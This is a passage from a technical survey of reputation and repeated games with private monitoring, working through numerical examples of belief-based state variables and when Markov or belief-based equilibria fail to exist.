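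*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) describes limits to these gains. If monitoring is public and players never randomise, every sequential equilibrium produces the same observable behaviour as some public equilibrium. A player who doesn't randomise can work out his own past actions from the public history, so remembering them adds nothing. Even when players randomise, public equilibria can deliver every sequential equilibrium payoff if signals are informative enough and players are patient enough. Private strategies therefore matter most when signals are crude or players are less patient.

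These equilibria also depend on players using their private records to choose between actions when they are indifferent. *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) generalises earlier objections to such equilibria and extends them to repeated games with public and private monitoring.

### When opponents see private signals

The firm can compute the public belief because it sees every signal that buyers see. If buyers received private signals, the firm would have to estimate what they believe, and its past actions would be evidence about those beliefs.

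Cisternas and Kolb (2020), in *Signaling with Private Monitoring*, study a leader who knows the state of the world θ and a follower who does not. The leader wants her action to be close to both θ and the follower's action. The follower cares only about the present and tries to match the leader's action. He privately sees a noisy signal of it. Their model runs in continuous time, but one round with simple numbers is enough to show the mechanism.

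Let θ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The follower thinks that the leader's first action a equals θ, and he sees a signal equal to a plus normal noise with variance 1. His best estimate of θ is half the signal, so if the signal is 2, his estimate is 1. If the leader also sees the signal, she knows his estimate, and, as in the reputation game, it makes no difference whether she chose 2 and the noise was 0 or chose 4 and the noise was −2.

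If she cannot see the signal, she has to predict his estimate from her own action. After choosing a, she expects his estimate to be a/2, which is 1 if she chose 2 and 2 if she chose 4. This expectation is a second-order belief, which Cisternas and Kolb call M. It affects what she wants to do next, so it belongs in her state.

To predict the leader's next action, the follower must now estimate M, the leader must then estimate his estimate of M, and so on. In this example, the follower assumes that a equals θ and hence that M equals θ/2, so his estimate of M is half his estimate of θ. The leader expects his estimate of M to be M/2. The chain stops quickly because each further belief is a fixed multiple of one already listed.

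Cisternas and Kolb prove a general version in which the leader also sees a noisy public signal of the follower's actions. When both players use linear strategies and the leader has followed hers,

M = χθ + (1 − χ)L.

Here L is the estimate of θ that an outsider would make from the public signal alone. The weight χ depends on time but not on chance. It equals the variance of the leader's belief about the follower's estimate divided by the variance of the follower's belief about θ. It starts at zero because both players initially know that the follower's estimate is the prior mean. In the numerical example, which has no public signal, L is 0 and χ is 1/2 after one round. As the public signal becomes perfectly precise, χ goes to zero, M and L both approach the follower's actual estimate, and a public belief is again enough.

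The formula fails after a deviation. A leader with θ = 2 who chose 4 instead of 2 expects the follower's estimate to be 2, although the formula gives 1. She must therefore track M separately, so her state consists of the date, θ, L and M. These are enough because the follower cannot see the deviation and keeps using the formula to interpret his signals.

Private monitoring also changes behaviour. Leaders with a higher θ have taken higher actions, so they expect the follower's estimate of θ to be higher, which leads them to take even higher actions. When the leader gets no feedback and is either fully patient or very impatient, the follower ends up knowing more about θ than he would if his belief were public. But when the leader is fully patient, the team's payoff is lower than it would be with a public belief.

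The effect is reversed in a related model of a politician who wants to appear neutral before an election. More biased politicians expect voters to have noticed their bias, so they do more to offset it, and their actions become less informative. The politician can be better off when she cannot observe her own reputation.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, give a general condition for such chains of beliefs about beliefs to stop. At some level, the beliefs must either be public or follow from beliefs at the previous level by a rule that everyone knows. In their model, players repeatedly receive private signals about a fixed hidden state and see one another's actions. If the private signals are independent given the hidden state and previous actions, the chain stops at the second level. Each player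 then needs only her own belief about the hidden state and a public description of how the others' beliefs are distributed in each possible state.

### Opponents with finitely many states

Another way to handle private monitoring is to restrict the strategies. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) studies repeated games without unknown types, in which each player sees only his own actions and outcomes. It considers strategies that a finite automaton can carry out. Such an automaton has a fixed list of private states, a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a rule for moving between states after each action and outcome. An opponent's private history then matters only through her current state, so a player can summarise his own history by a probability distribution over her possible states. This distribution does not become more complicated as the game goes on.

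Different histories can put a player in the same state of his own automaton but leave him with different beliefs about his opponent's state. Phelan and Skrzypacz show how to compute the set of beliefs that can arise in each state, and prove that it is enough to check incentives at the extreme points of these sets. For example, if the opponent is either cooperating or punishing, a player's belief is the probability p that she is punishing. Suppose p can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3 when he is in the cooperating state himself. His expected gain from cooperating instead of making a single deviation is a linear function of p, so if it is nonnegative at both 0.05 and 0.3, it is nonnegative everywhere between them.

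The method tests whether a proposed strategy is an equilibrium, allowing for deviations of any kind, but it does not find all the equilibria of a game. Phelan and Skrzypacz apply it to two firms that set prices secretly and deter undercutting with temporary price wars. They find that one-period wars are more robust to private monitoring than two-period wars.

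## Which features of an i.i.d. environment does the argument need?

In an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) environment, the probabilities of signals and shocks depend only on the type and the current actions, and they do so in the same way in every period. The proof of the best-reply claim relied on this in the updating rule and in the Bellman equation, which has the same function V on both sides.

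Real markets have deadlines, lasting shocks and buyers with short memories. The best-reply claim usually still holds in such markets if the state also includes anything else that helps predict buyers' choices, the firm's payoffs or the next signal.

| Assumption | How it can fail | State that is then enough |
|---|---|---|
| Signals are independent over time, given type and actions | A bad review makes the next good one less likely | Belief and last signal |
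| Payoffs and discounting are constant | The game has a known last period | Belief and periods left |
| Commitment types have no memory | One type plays tit-for-tat | Belief and last buyer's choice |
| Types are permanent | New owners take over unseen | Belief alone, with a new updating rule |
| No shock to payoffs lasts | Demand stays high or low | Joint belief over type and demand, and the firm's knowledge of demand |
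| Every opponent sees all past signals | Records go back two periods | The record itself |
| Buyers know how signals arise | Buyers are unsure how hard it is to succeed | Joint belief over type and signal structure |

### Signals that depend on earlier signals

The probability ρ(y|a) appears both in Bayes' rule and in the firm's forecast of the next belief, and it does not depend on earlier signals in either place.

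In the numerical example, a good signal has probability 0.8 if the firm works and 0.3 if it shirks. Suppose that reviewers copy one another, so that after a bad signal these probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.15. Buyers start with a belief of 0.2 and expect a normal firm to shirk. Their belief is still 0.16 after one good and one bad signal in either order, because a good signal remains 8/3 times as likely from a committed firm as from a normal one. But effort raises the chance of a good signal by 0.25 if the last signal was bad and by 0.5 if it was good, so it may be worth its cost only in the second case. Adding the last signal to the belief gives a sufficient state.

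If the lasting influence is a machine fault that nobody can observe, the state is the buyers' joint belief over the fault and the type. If yesterday's effort affects today's signal, the firm's private memory of its own effort becomes useful again. Buyers then need a joint belief over the type and the last effort, and the firm needs to know both that belief and the effort it chose.

### Deadlines and calendars

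The Bellman equation fails if the game has a known last period, because a given belief is worth less as the end approaches. Suppose buyers always expect a normal firm to shirk, δ is 0.9 and the belief is 0.4. A good signal raises the belief to 0.64, at which buyers choose the high-priced product, and a bad signal lowers it to 0.16.

With one period left, the firm shirks because it has no future to protect. With two left, working costs 1 and raises the chance of earning 3 rather than 1 in the last period by 0.5. That increase is worth only 0.9, so the firm shirks again. With three left, a belief of 0.64 is worth 4.44 over the last two periods and a belief of 0.16 is worth 1.9. Working is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.54, or about 1.14, so the firm works. The firm's best action at a given belief therefore depends on the number of periods left, as in the chain-store game, so the state has to include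 that number.

Seasonal costs or a discount factor that follows a known calendar also require adding the date to the state. A random end requires no such addition if the game continues each period with a constant probability γ, because the firm then behaves as if its discount factor were δγ.

### Commitment types that remember

The updating formula assumes that the commitment type plays the same action c after every history. A tit-for-tat firm instead plays H if the last buyer chose the high-priced product and L if she did not. Suppose everyone sees past buyers' choices, buyers assign probability 0.6 to this type, and they expect a normal firm to shirk.

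If the last buyer chose the high-priced product, the next one expects H with probability 0.6 and also chooses the high-priced product. If the last buyer chose the low-priced product, the next one expects L from both types and chooses the low-priced product too. Signals then can't separate the types, so the belief stays at 0.6 and buyers keep choosing the low-priced product. Adding the last buyer's choice to the state distinguishes the two situations.

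The same repair applies to any type with a finite memory. For a firm that works until its first bad signal and then gives up, the state must include whether a bad signal has occurred. If the type reacts to events that buyers cannot see, buyers need a joint belief over the type and the contents of its memory. If the type can react to every detail of the past, the state may again have to include the whole record.

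A commitment type can respond to current events without conditioning on past ones. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) consider a defender who fights whenever she detects an attack in the current period. Because she applies this rule every period, the belief over types is still a sufficient statistic.

### Types that change unseen

Suppose that after each period, with probability λ, a new owner takes over the firm without buyers noticing, and that chance draws the new owner's type from the prior μ₀. The next belief is then

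μ′ = (1 − λ)φ(μ, y) + λμ₀.

The updated belief depends only on μ and y, so the belief is still a sufficient statistic. With λ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.2, a good signal raises the belief to 0.38 rather than 0.4. A good signal followed by a bad one now leads to a belief of 0.154, while the reverse order leads to 0.189, because the older signal may describe a previous owner. The belief always stays between 0.02 and 0.92, so a firm can't permanently ruin its reputation or put it beyond doubt. If an owner gets nothing after leaving, he discounts the next period by δ(1 − λ).

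The formula relies on a constant chance of replacement. If owners always retired after ten years, buyers would need to track how long the current owner might have been there.

Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, note that models of this kind brought changing types into the reputation literature. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, use the same idea to model a competitive market. Firms that have done poorly leave, and some come back under a new name. A newcomer's reputation is an outcome of the market rather than a given prior, and in the steady state it is the lowest among active firms.

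### Private shocks that last one period

Each period, a firm may also see something that affects its payoffs but that the public never learns. Luo and Wolitzky give the example of a seafood restaurant's chef, adapted from earlier work by Harry Pei. Each day's catch is good or bad with equal probability, independently of other days. The chef sees the catch and chooses high or low effort, while a customer decides whether to trust him. Later customers see his past effort but not the past catches. The chef's payoff comes first in each cell.

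| | Good catch, trust | Good catch, no trust | Bad catch, trust | Bad catch, no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1 − w, −1 | −1 − z, 0 |
| L | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The chef could let his effort depend on catches from last week. Luo and Wolitzky point out that this would not change the set of equilibrium payoffs, for the same reason that a firm can ignore its own past effort. With Markov customers, his value at the start of a day, before he sees the catch θ, satisfies

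V(μ) = ½ Σ_θ maxₐ { (1 − δ)u(θ, a, b(μ)) + δV(φ(μ, a)) }.

Today's catch directly affects only today's choice. A chef who had bad fish yesterday has the same chance of getting good fish today as one who had good fish yesterday.

Independence limits what customers can learn. Suppose that one commitment type works only on good catches, while another works on half of all days at random. A customer who trusts the chef gets 0.5 on average if he is the selective type and −0.25 if he is the random type. If she is sure that he is one of the two, she trusts him only if the selective type has probability at least 1/3. But both types work half the time, so no record of effort can change their relative odds, even though which type they face matters most to customers. The belief still summarises the record.

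If w and z are positive, effort lowers a normal chef's payoff more on a bad catch than on a good one. Suppose he works half the time but sometimes works on bad catches and shirks on good ones. He could move some of that effort to good catches without changing how often he works. The public record would look the same and his future payoffs would not change, but he would gain w per unit of effort moved if customers trust him and z if they do not. In equilibrium, a normal chef who works half the time must therefore work on the good catches.

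Luo and Wolitzky use this reasoning to show that when the selective type is the only commitment type, a very patient chef earns at least about 3/2 in every equilibrium, however small that type's prior probability. If w and z are both negative, so that effort lowers his payoff less when the catch is bad, his lowest equilibrium payoff approaches 0 as that probability shrinks.

### Shocks that persist

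Moving effort between catches was harmless because today's catch did not predict tomorrow's. Suppose instead that the catch stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and that customers expect both a normal and a committed chef to work only on good catches. Customers then learn nothing about the chef's type from effort, but they do learn whether the catch was good. After a day of high effort, a customer expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 from trusting the chef. After a day of low effort, she expects −0.7 and stays away, even though her belief about the chef's type is the same in both cases.

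The chef now has a reason to mislead customers by working on a bad catch. If customers trust him, doing so lowers his payoff by 1 + w today but wins the trust of tomorrow's customer, which adds 2 to his payoff tomorrow, holding his action tomorrow fixed. With w = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, he loses 1.5 today for a discounted gain of 1.8. Working only on good catches is therefore not an equilibrium strategy here, even though effort lowers his payoff more on a bad catch.

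Customers need a joint belief. Let μ(k, θ) be the probability that the chef is of type k and today's catch is θ, let s_k(a|θ) be the probability that this type then chooses effort a, and let P(θ′|θ) be the probability that θ′ follows θ. After seeing a, the next joint belief is

μ′(k, θ′) = Σ_θ μ(k, θ)s_k(a|θ)P(θ′|θ) / Σ_{j,θ} μ(j, θ)s_j(a|θ).

The chef also knows the actual catch, so his own state is this joint belief together with θ, even after a deviation.

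Escobar and Toikka explain that with independent shocks, players have private information only about current payoffs. With persistent shocks, they also have private information about future payoffs, so they may act to influence what others infer. Their model has several long-lived players who report their costs to one another. In one example, two firms want the cheaper one to serve each buyer. Requiring each firm to report each of its two possible costs half the time keeps reports honest enough when costs are independent over time. But if costs persist with probability 0.9, a firm can make 45% of the sales instead of 25% by reporting its lower cost exactly when its rival reported a high cost in the previous period.

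### A permanent state that opponents care about

A state that never changes can be treated as part of the type. The public belief is then still a sufficient statistic, but the probability of commitment alone is not. In a draft of *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, Pei (2018) gives the example of an incumbent who knows whether the price elasticity of demand is high or low. An entrant who stays out gets 0. If she enters, she gets 2 if the incumbent accommodates her. If he fights, she gets −1 when the elasticity is high and 1 when it is low.

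Suppose an entrant assigns probability 0.8 to the incumbent being committed to fighting and 0.7 to the elasticity being high. She expects a normal incumbent to accommodate. If commitment and elasticity are independent, her expected payoff from entry is 0.08, so she enters. If the incumbent is always committed when elasticity is high, her expected payoff is −0.2, so she stays out. The two separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so she needs the joint distribution to decide.

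Building a reputation can then backfire. Suppose commitment and high elasticity are independent, with prior probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. Entrants expect a normal incumbent to fight only if the elasticity is low. After one fight, the probability of commitment rises to 0.18, but the probability of high elasticity falls to 0.09. The next entrant is certain that the incumbent will fight, but she enters anyway. Entrants learn nothing from further fights, because all the types they still consider possible would fight.

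The published version, *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei 2020), proves that this problem is general. Whenever opponents' best reply to a commitment action depends on the state and commitment is rare enough, then for some specification of the long-lived player's payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which he gets strictly less than his commitment payoff, the payoff he would get by committing to the action if opponents knew the state.

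Reputation works better when high effort costs a high-quality firm less than a low-quality one. In Pei's product-choice game, effort costs a high-quality firm 1 and a low-quality firm 4/3 when consumers trust it, and consumers want to trust a hard-working firm only if its quality is high. If the prior probability of high quality is above 1/2, a patient firm earns at least 1 when its quality is high and at least 2/3 when it is low. If the prior is below 1/2 and commitment is rare, equilibrium payoffs and behaviour are unique. A high-quality firm always works, while a low-quality firm randomizes once and for all between always working and never working. With a prior of 0.4 and a negligible probability of commitment types, the low-quality firm chooses always to work with probability 2/3, which makes consumers indifferent after they see high effort.

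### Opponents who see only recent records

Updating each belief from the previous one assumes that tomorrow's buyer knows everything today's buyer knows. Suppose instead that each buyer sees only the last two signals. She starts from a prior of 0.2 and expects a normal firm to shirk. Her belief is 0.16 after either good-then-bad or bad-then-good. If the next signal is good, the first record becomes bad-then-good and the next buyer's belief is again 0.16, but the second becomes good-then-good and the next buyer's belief is 0.64.

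The state must therefore be the ordered record. Even if a website displayed only the number of good signals among the last two, the firm would want to remember their order, because it determines which signal will drop out next. If buyers saw different private signals, the firm would also face the chains of beliefs about beliefs described in the previous section.

Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which new entrants see only the last few periods of the long-lived player's behaviour. Short-lived players gradually come to trust an opportunistic player again even though they can see for certain that he is opportunistic, so the degree of trust changes while the belief stays at zero. With complete records and permanent types, a belief of zero would be permanent, but with short records a lapse eventually disappears from view. A player whose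 last lapse is about to disappear therefore has more to gain from behaving well than one who has just lapsed. An opponent can trust him for now, knowing that he wants a clean record so that he can exploit somebody later. Liu and Skrzypacz call the result a reputation bubble, in which informed opponents benefit at the expense of their uninformed successors.

*Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games* (Sperisen, 2015) examines a game between a mechanic and his customers in which a concern for reputation harms everyone. The equilibrium behaviour from the game with full records still holds even without full records, if customers see enough recent history.

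### Buyers who misread the signals

Buyers apply Bayes' rule with the signal probabilities they believe, while the firm forecasts with the true ones. If all buyers are certain of the same wrong probabilities, their new belief still depends only on their current belief and the new signal. The best-reply claim still holds as long as the firm knows how buyers are mistaken.

More has to change if buyers are unsure how signals arise. Suppose they assign probability 1/2, independently of the firm's type, to the market being easy, meaning that a good signal has a 0.8 chance even if the firm shirks. Otherwise, they believe the usual signal probabilities apply. After a good signal, the belief in commitment rises from 0.2 to only 0.27, while the probability of an easy market rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A buyer who was certain that the market was easy would not revise her belief about the firm. The state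 must therefore be a joint belief over types and signal structures.

Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies buyers who learn about the firm's type and the signal structure at the same time but may have ruled out the true signal structure. Their posterior odds that the firm is committed equal the prior odds times the probability of the record if the firm is committed, divided by its probability if the firm is normal. Both probabilities are averages over the signal structures that buyers consider possible.

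Vong concludes that a small error in buyers' beliefs can remove the whole benefit of reputation. In the product-choice game with the numbers used here, a patient firm that everyone knows to be normal can earn at most 1.6. If buyers think it may be committed to high effort and understand the signals, it earns at least about 2. If buyers instead judge normal firms correctly but wrongly believe that a committed firm would produce good signals with probability 0.81 rather than 0.8, this gain disappears. No behaviour can produce good signals more than 80% of the time on average, so a long record fits a hard-working normal firm slightly better than the committed firm buyers imagine. Buyers gradually stop believing that the firm is committed, and according to Vong a sufficiently patient normal firm is again limited to 1.6, however small the error.

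Buyers' belief that the firm is committed does fade if the firm behaves as they expect, but very slowly. When buyers expect a normal firm to work and it does, the odds of commitment take about 7,200 periods to fall by a factor of ten. But the conclusion about payoffs is doubtful because it conflicts with a bound implied by the method Vong uses to show when reputation effects survive.

Suppose the firm works in every period, whatever its equilibrium strategy. Buyers in this model care about the signal itself, and a buyer chooses the low-priced product only if she thinks the probability of a good signal is at most 0.55. The true probability is 0.8, so the 0.81 supposed for the commitment type is a far better forecast than hers. In such a period, the logarithm of the belief in commitment rises by at least 0.137 on average. In any other period, it falls by at most about 0.0003 on average. Since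 the belief cannot exceed 1, buyers can choose the low-priced product in at most about one period in 430 over a long horizon. A very patient firm can therefore earn about 1.995 by always working, so no equilibrium can give it much less than that, which rules out a payoff of 1.6.

The gap in the proof seems to be in a step that averages buyers' mistakes over histories, weighting each history by how often it occurs. A patient firm's incentives can depend on rare histories, such as very long runs of good signals, after which buyers become convinced that it is committed. Larger errors could still destroy the benefit of reputation. If buyers expected a committed firm to produce good signals 99% of the time, the same calculation would guarantee the firm nothing.

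## Does a Markov equilibrium always exist?

A firm that faces Markov buyers has a Markov best reply whatever they conjecture about it, but an equilibrium also requires the conjecture to be correct. Changing the conjecture to match the firm's best reply changes how buyers interpret signals, and the firm may then prefer a different strategy.

In the numerical example with noisy signals, buyers would be wrong to be sure that a normal firm works at a given belief p. Signals could not then change their belief, so effort would cost the firm one unit without any future benefit, and it would shirk. Buyers would also be wrong to expect a normal firm to shirk at every belief, because a patient firm would then do best to work about half the time.

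If the firm is impatient, with δ below 1/2, future gains can never make up for the cost of effort, so always shirking is a Markov equilibrium. In any Markov equilibrium, a patient firm must randomise between effort and shirking at some beliefs, with probabilities that make signals just informative enough to leave it indifferent. The existence claim is that such probabilities can always be found.

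### Summaries that anyone can compute

Anyone with the record can work out the date, the last signal or the number of good signals without a conjecture about strategies. Tang and colleagues call such summaries of the past strategy-independent. The public belief in a reputation game is strategy-dependent, because the same record leads to different beliefs under different conjectures.

An equilibrium based on strategy-independent summaries is guaranteed to exist if the summaries are mutually sufficient information. Let Kⁱ be player i's summary of his own information. The summaries are mutually sufficient if each Kⁱ is an information state for player i whenever the other players base their strategies on their own summaries. This must be true for all such strategies, not just those used in equilibrium. The condition holds, for example, if each player's summary predicts the current hidden state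 and the other players' summaries as well as his full history does.

Tang and colleagues prove that a finite game with mutually sufficient information has at least one sequential equilibrium in which every player uses only his summary. No player could gain in this equilibrium by remembering more. The proof derives each player's best replies from a dynamic program and looks for strategies that are best replies to one another. Such strategies exist because a strategy here is a finite list of probabilities, and small changes in the list change payoffs only slightly. (A stronger condition, unilaterally sufficient information, concerns which payoffs survive rather than existence.)

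In a reputation game with a last period, the full public history, together with the firm's knowledge of its type, is mutually sufficient, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in public strategies. A tally of good and bad signals is not mutually sufficient, because the same tally can correspond to different beliefs, as in the earlier example.

The guarantee does not extend to strategy-dependent beliefs. A belief-based strategy specifies what to do at every possible belief. A small change in the conjectured strategy changes the belief after a given signal, and the action specified at the new belief may be completely different.

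Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, prove that a belief-based equilibrium exists if the rule for updating beliefs is the same for all strategies. Suppose buyers learn about a firm only from laboratory tests of a fixed quality that effort does not affect. Their conjecture about effort then does not affect what they learn, but reputation also gives the firm no motive to work, because effort cannot change the test results.

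Ouyang and colleagues construct an equilibrium for another special class of games, in which players have private information about a process they cannot influence and no player's information affects her own payoff. Each player is then willing to ignore her private information, so her actions reveal nothing about it. Reputation games fall outside this class because the normal and committed types behave differently and buyers learn from the difference.

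### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

Tang and colleagues give a two-stage zero-sum game that has no equilibrium based on beliefs. A hidden number X₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees it and chooses U₁, also +1 or −1. The new hidden number is X₂ = X₁U₁. Alice gets a bonus c if she chooses +1, where 0 < c < 1/3.

Bob sees Alice's choice but neither hidden number, and he chooses U or D. Alice then gets 2 if X₂ is +1 and he chose U, 1 if X₂ is −1 and he chose D, and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever she gains.

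Let β₊ and β₋ be the probabilities that Bob chooses U after seeing +1 and −1. Alice's expected total payoff is then as follows.

| What Alice sees | She chooses −1 | She chooses +1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = −1 | 2β₋ | c + 1 − β₊ |
| X₁ = +1 | 1 − β₋ | c + 2β₊ |

Alice is indifferent in both rows when 2β₋ + β₊ = 1 + c and β₋ + 2β₊ = 1 − c. The only solution is β₋ = 1/3 + c and β₊ = 1/3 − c. With c = 0.1, Bob chooses U about 43% of the time after −1 and 23% after +1. Alice then gets about 0.867 if X₁ = −1 and 0.567 if X₁ = +1, whatever she does. Her average payoff is 2/3 + c/2, or about 0.717.

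Bob's expected cost is 2b if he plays U and 1 − b if he plays D, where b is his belief that X₂ is +1. He is willing to randomise only when these are equal, which happens at b = 1/3. Alice can keep b at 1/3 after either of her actions by making X₂ equal to +1 with probability 1/3, whatever X₁ is. She then plays +1 when X₁ and X₂ are both +1, which has probability 1/2 × 1/3, or both −1, which has probability 1/2 × 2/3, so b is 1/3 after Bob sees +1. The same calculation gives 1/3 after −1.

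No other equilibrium exists. Bob can hold Alice to 2/3 + c/2 with the probabilities above, and in a zero-sum game her equilibrium strategy must guarantee her that much. If one of her actions left him with a belief other than 1/3, he would have a strictly better reply to that action than randomising, and she would get less. She cannot avoid this by using only one action, because b would then be 1/2 after it. So b must be 1/3 after both actions, which requires her to make X₂ positive with probability 1/3 in both cases. She therefore randomises whether X₁ is −1 or +1, so she must be indifferent in both rows of the table, and this determines Bob's probabilities.

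Bob therefore has the same belief about X₂ after both actions but has to behave differently. If he used the same probability β after both, Alice's gain from choosing +1 rather than −1 would be c + 1 − 3β when X₁ is −1 and c + 3β − 1 when X₁ is +1. These gains add up to 2c, so they cannot both be zero. To keep Alice from simply taking the bonus, Bob has to treat her slightly worse after +1.

### What the uninformed player has to remember

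Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which one player knows which of several payoff tables applies and the other does not. The value of the remaining game depends only on the uninformed player's belief and, if the game has a last period, on the time left. The informed player knows her own strategy, so she can calculate this belief and play optimally based on it.

An optimal strategy for the uninformed player, by contrast, must limit his losses against everything his opponent might do, so he cannot rely on a conjecture about her. He needs another state variable, such as the most that each of her types can still win from him. Bernard De Meyer's dual game makes this idea precise. In the dual game, the informed player chooses her own type, and an amount that depends on the type is deducted from her payoff. The list of these amounts replaces the belief as the state.

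Allowances work in the game between Alice and Bob. With c = 0.1, Bob starts with an allowance of 0.867 for an Alice who saw −1 and 0.567 for one who saw +1. If she chooses +1, she has already won 0.1, so the allowances fall to 0.767 and 0.467. Bob meets both exactly by choosing U with probability 0.233. If she chooses −1, the allowances stay the same, and he must choose U with probability 0.433.

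Bergin (1992), in *Player type distributions as state variables and information revelation*, found that in discounted zero-sum repeated games, beliefs can serve as state variables if the value function is differentiable. At a belief where the function is smooth, its slope determines how much each type should get, so the belief determines the allowances. At a kink, several sets of allowances fit the same belief. Bob's expected loss in the second stage is the smaller of 2b and 1 − b, which has a kink at b = 1/3.

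The hidden number in this game changes with Alice's action, whereas a type in a standard reputation game is permanent, but the problem remains even with a permanent type. Suppose Alice is left-handed or right-handed with equal probability. She hides a coin in one hand and Bob guesses which. Both then see the coin, and Bob guesses whether she is left-handed. Alice gets 1 for each of Bob's wrong guesses, plus a bonus c between 0 and 1 if she hid the coin in her stronger hand.

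She can guarantee the value of this game, 1 + c/2, only by using each hand half the time whatever her type. Bob's belief that she is left-handed is then 1/2 whichever hand held the coin. To stop her from always using her stronger hand, his probability of guessing "left-handed" has to be exactly c higher after he finds the coin in her left hand than after he finds it in her right.

### The dispute over existence

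Ouyang and colleagues studied finite games in which each player privately observes her own state and everyone sees all actions. In a common-information equilibrium, a player's action depends on her current private state and on beliefs that everyone can calculate from shared information. They conjectured that such an equilibrium always exists. They pointed out that it would exist if, in some ordinary equilibrium, each player acted the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same belief.

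Ouyang and colleagues knew that the usual existence proof did not apply, because payoffs can jump as beliefs change. In their main example, two transmitters share a channel, and a transmission fails if both send at once. Suppose the first transmitter has a packet waiting and thinks the second has one with probability 1/2. In the last period, if the second believes the first has a packet with probability just below 2/3, the first expects a payoff of 0, because each will try to send any packet it has. If that probability is 2/3 or higher, the second waits and the first gets 1. The two-period version still has a common-information equilibrium, and they computed one numerically.

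The game with the hidden number refutes the conjecture. Tang and colleagues note that an example in a 2023 paper on games among teams, by Tang and others, had already refuted it. Ouyang and colleagues' strategies may also use a second belief, calculated as if actions revealed nothing about private information, but this does not help Bob because it gives X₂ equal chances of being +1 and −1 after either action. Adding Alice's last action to the public state would restore an equilibrium, but Bob would then be responding to more than beliefs.

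Tavafoghi and colleagues state a theorem that every zero-sum game in their class has a belief-based equilibrium. Their proof works backwards from the last period. They show that a stage has a solution if the next stage's payoffs are continuous in the belief. They then rely on a result that, in zero-sum games, the equilibrium payoff changes continuously with the prior.

That result is about a player's payoff averaged over her types, but the backward procedure needs continuity for each type separately, because players know their own types when they act. In the hidden-number game, Alice's average second-stage payoff peaks at 2/3 when b is 1/3, without any jump. But Bob switches from U to D as b rises past 1/3, so her payoff jumps from 2 to 0 if X₂ is +1 and from 0 to 1 if X₂ is −1.

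The definitions also differ, because Tavafoghi and colleagues let players form a joint belief about the current state and whatever private information the others retain. If Alice retains only X₂, Bob's belief is the same after either action, and no belief-based equilibrium exists. If she also retains X₁, Bob knows after +1 that X₁ and X₂ are equal, and after −1 that they are opposite. His belief then differs between the two actions, so he can respond to the one she took.

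This workaround is not available in the coin game, where Alice's only private information is her handedness. The public belief is 1/2 after every first round, but Bob's response must depend on where the coin was. An equilibrium exists only if the summary of the public record includes the coin's location, so the theorem does not hold as a general claim about reducing the record to beliefs.

Much of the theory still holds. The value of a zero-sum game depends continuously on the belief. A Markov equilibrium exists when updating does not depend on strategies, and the backward procedure produces one whenever every stage has a solution. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, state the procedure with this condition and say that such equilibria may not always exist. They also point out that other work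 on zero-sum games relies on two properties that general games lack, namely that the value is unique and that a player's strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with her opponent's from another.

### Failure in a reputation game

The existence claim can also fail with one normal type, one commitment type and short-lived buyers. Suppose the firm in the product-choice game makes two sales and everyone sees its effort in the first. Between the sales, it publicly chooses red or blue packaging, and red saves it 0.4. A committed firm always works and picks each colour half the time. The prior probability of commitment is 0.2, and the firm does not discount.

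A normal firm shirks in the second sale and gets 3 if the buyer chooses the high-priced product and 1 if not. The buyer always chooses that product if the belief is above 1/2, never chooses it if the belief is below 1/2, and may choose it with any probability if the belief is exactly 1/2. We can then work backwards to the packaging decision to find the only possible outcomes.

| Belief before packaging | Chance of high-priced purchase after red | After blue | Normal firm's payoff from here on |
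|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Exactly 1/2 | x | x + 0.2 | 1.4 + 2x |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

In the first and last rows, a normal firm chooses red more often than blue, so the belief is higher after blue. In the middle row, the firm must choose each colour half the time. If it chose red more often, the buyer would choose the high-priced product only after blue, and the firm would switch to blue. The reverse would happen if it chose blue more often. The belief is therefore 1/2 after both colours, yet the buyer must favour blue by 0.2 to make up for blue's extra cost.

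Effort in the first sale costs 1. If a normal firm shirks in that sale, the belief falls to 0 and the firm gets 1.4 from then on. If it works and the belief stays below 1/2, it also gets 1.4, so it prefers to shirk. If it works and the belief rises above 1/2, it gets at least 3, so it prefers to work. But if buyers expect a normal firm to work for certain, the belief stays at 0.2 even after effort, so the firm prefers to shirk.

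A normal firm must therefore work with probability 1/4, which raises the belief to 1/2 after high effort. The continuation must then be worth 2.4, so x is 0.5. In the only equilibrium, the second buyer chooses the high-priced product with probability 0.5 after red and 0.7 after blue, although the belief is the same in both cases, so no Markov equilibrium exists, even if strategies may depend on the date. The same reasoning applies to every prior between 0 and 1/2.

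Small differences in buyers' tastes can restore existence. Suppose the second buyer's tastes are private, and the belief at which she switches products is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Her probability of choosing the high-priced product then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the belief rises over that range. The game now has a Markov equilibrium in which the belief is 0.500 after red and 0.504 after blue, and she again chooses the high-priced product with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7. Behaviour is almost the same as before, but the small difference in beliefs now explains why her choice probabilities differ after red and blue.

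### Public randomisation and games without a last period

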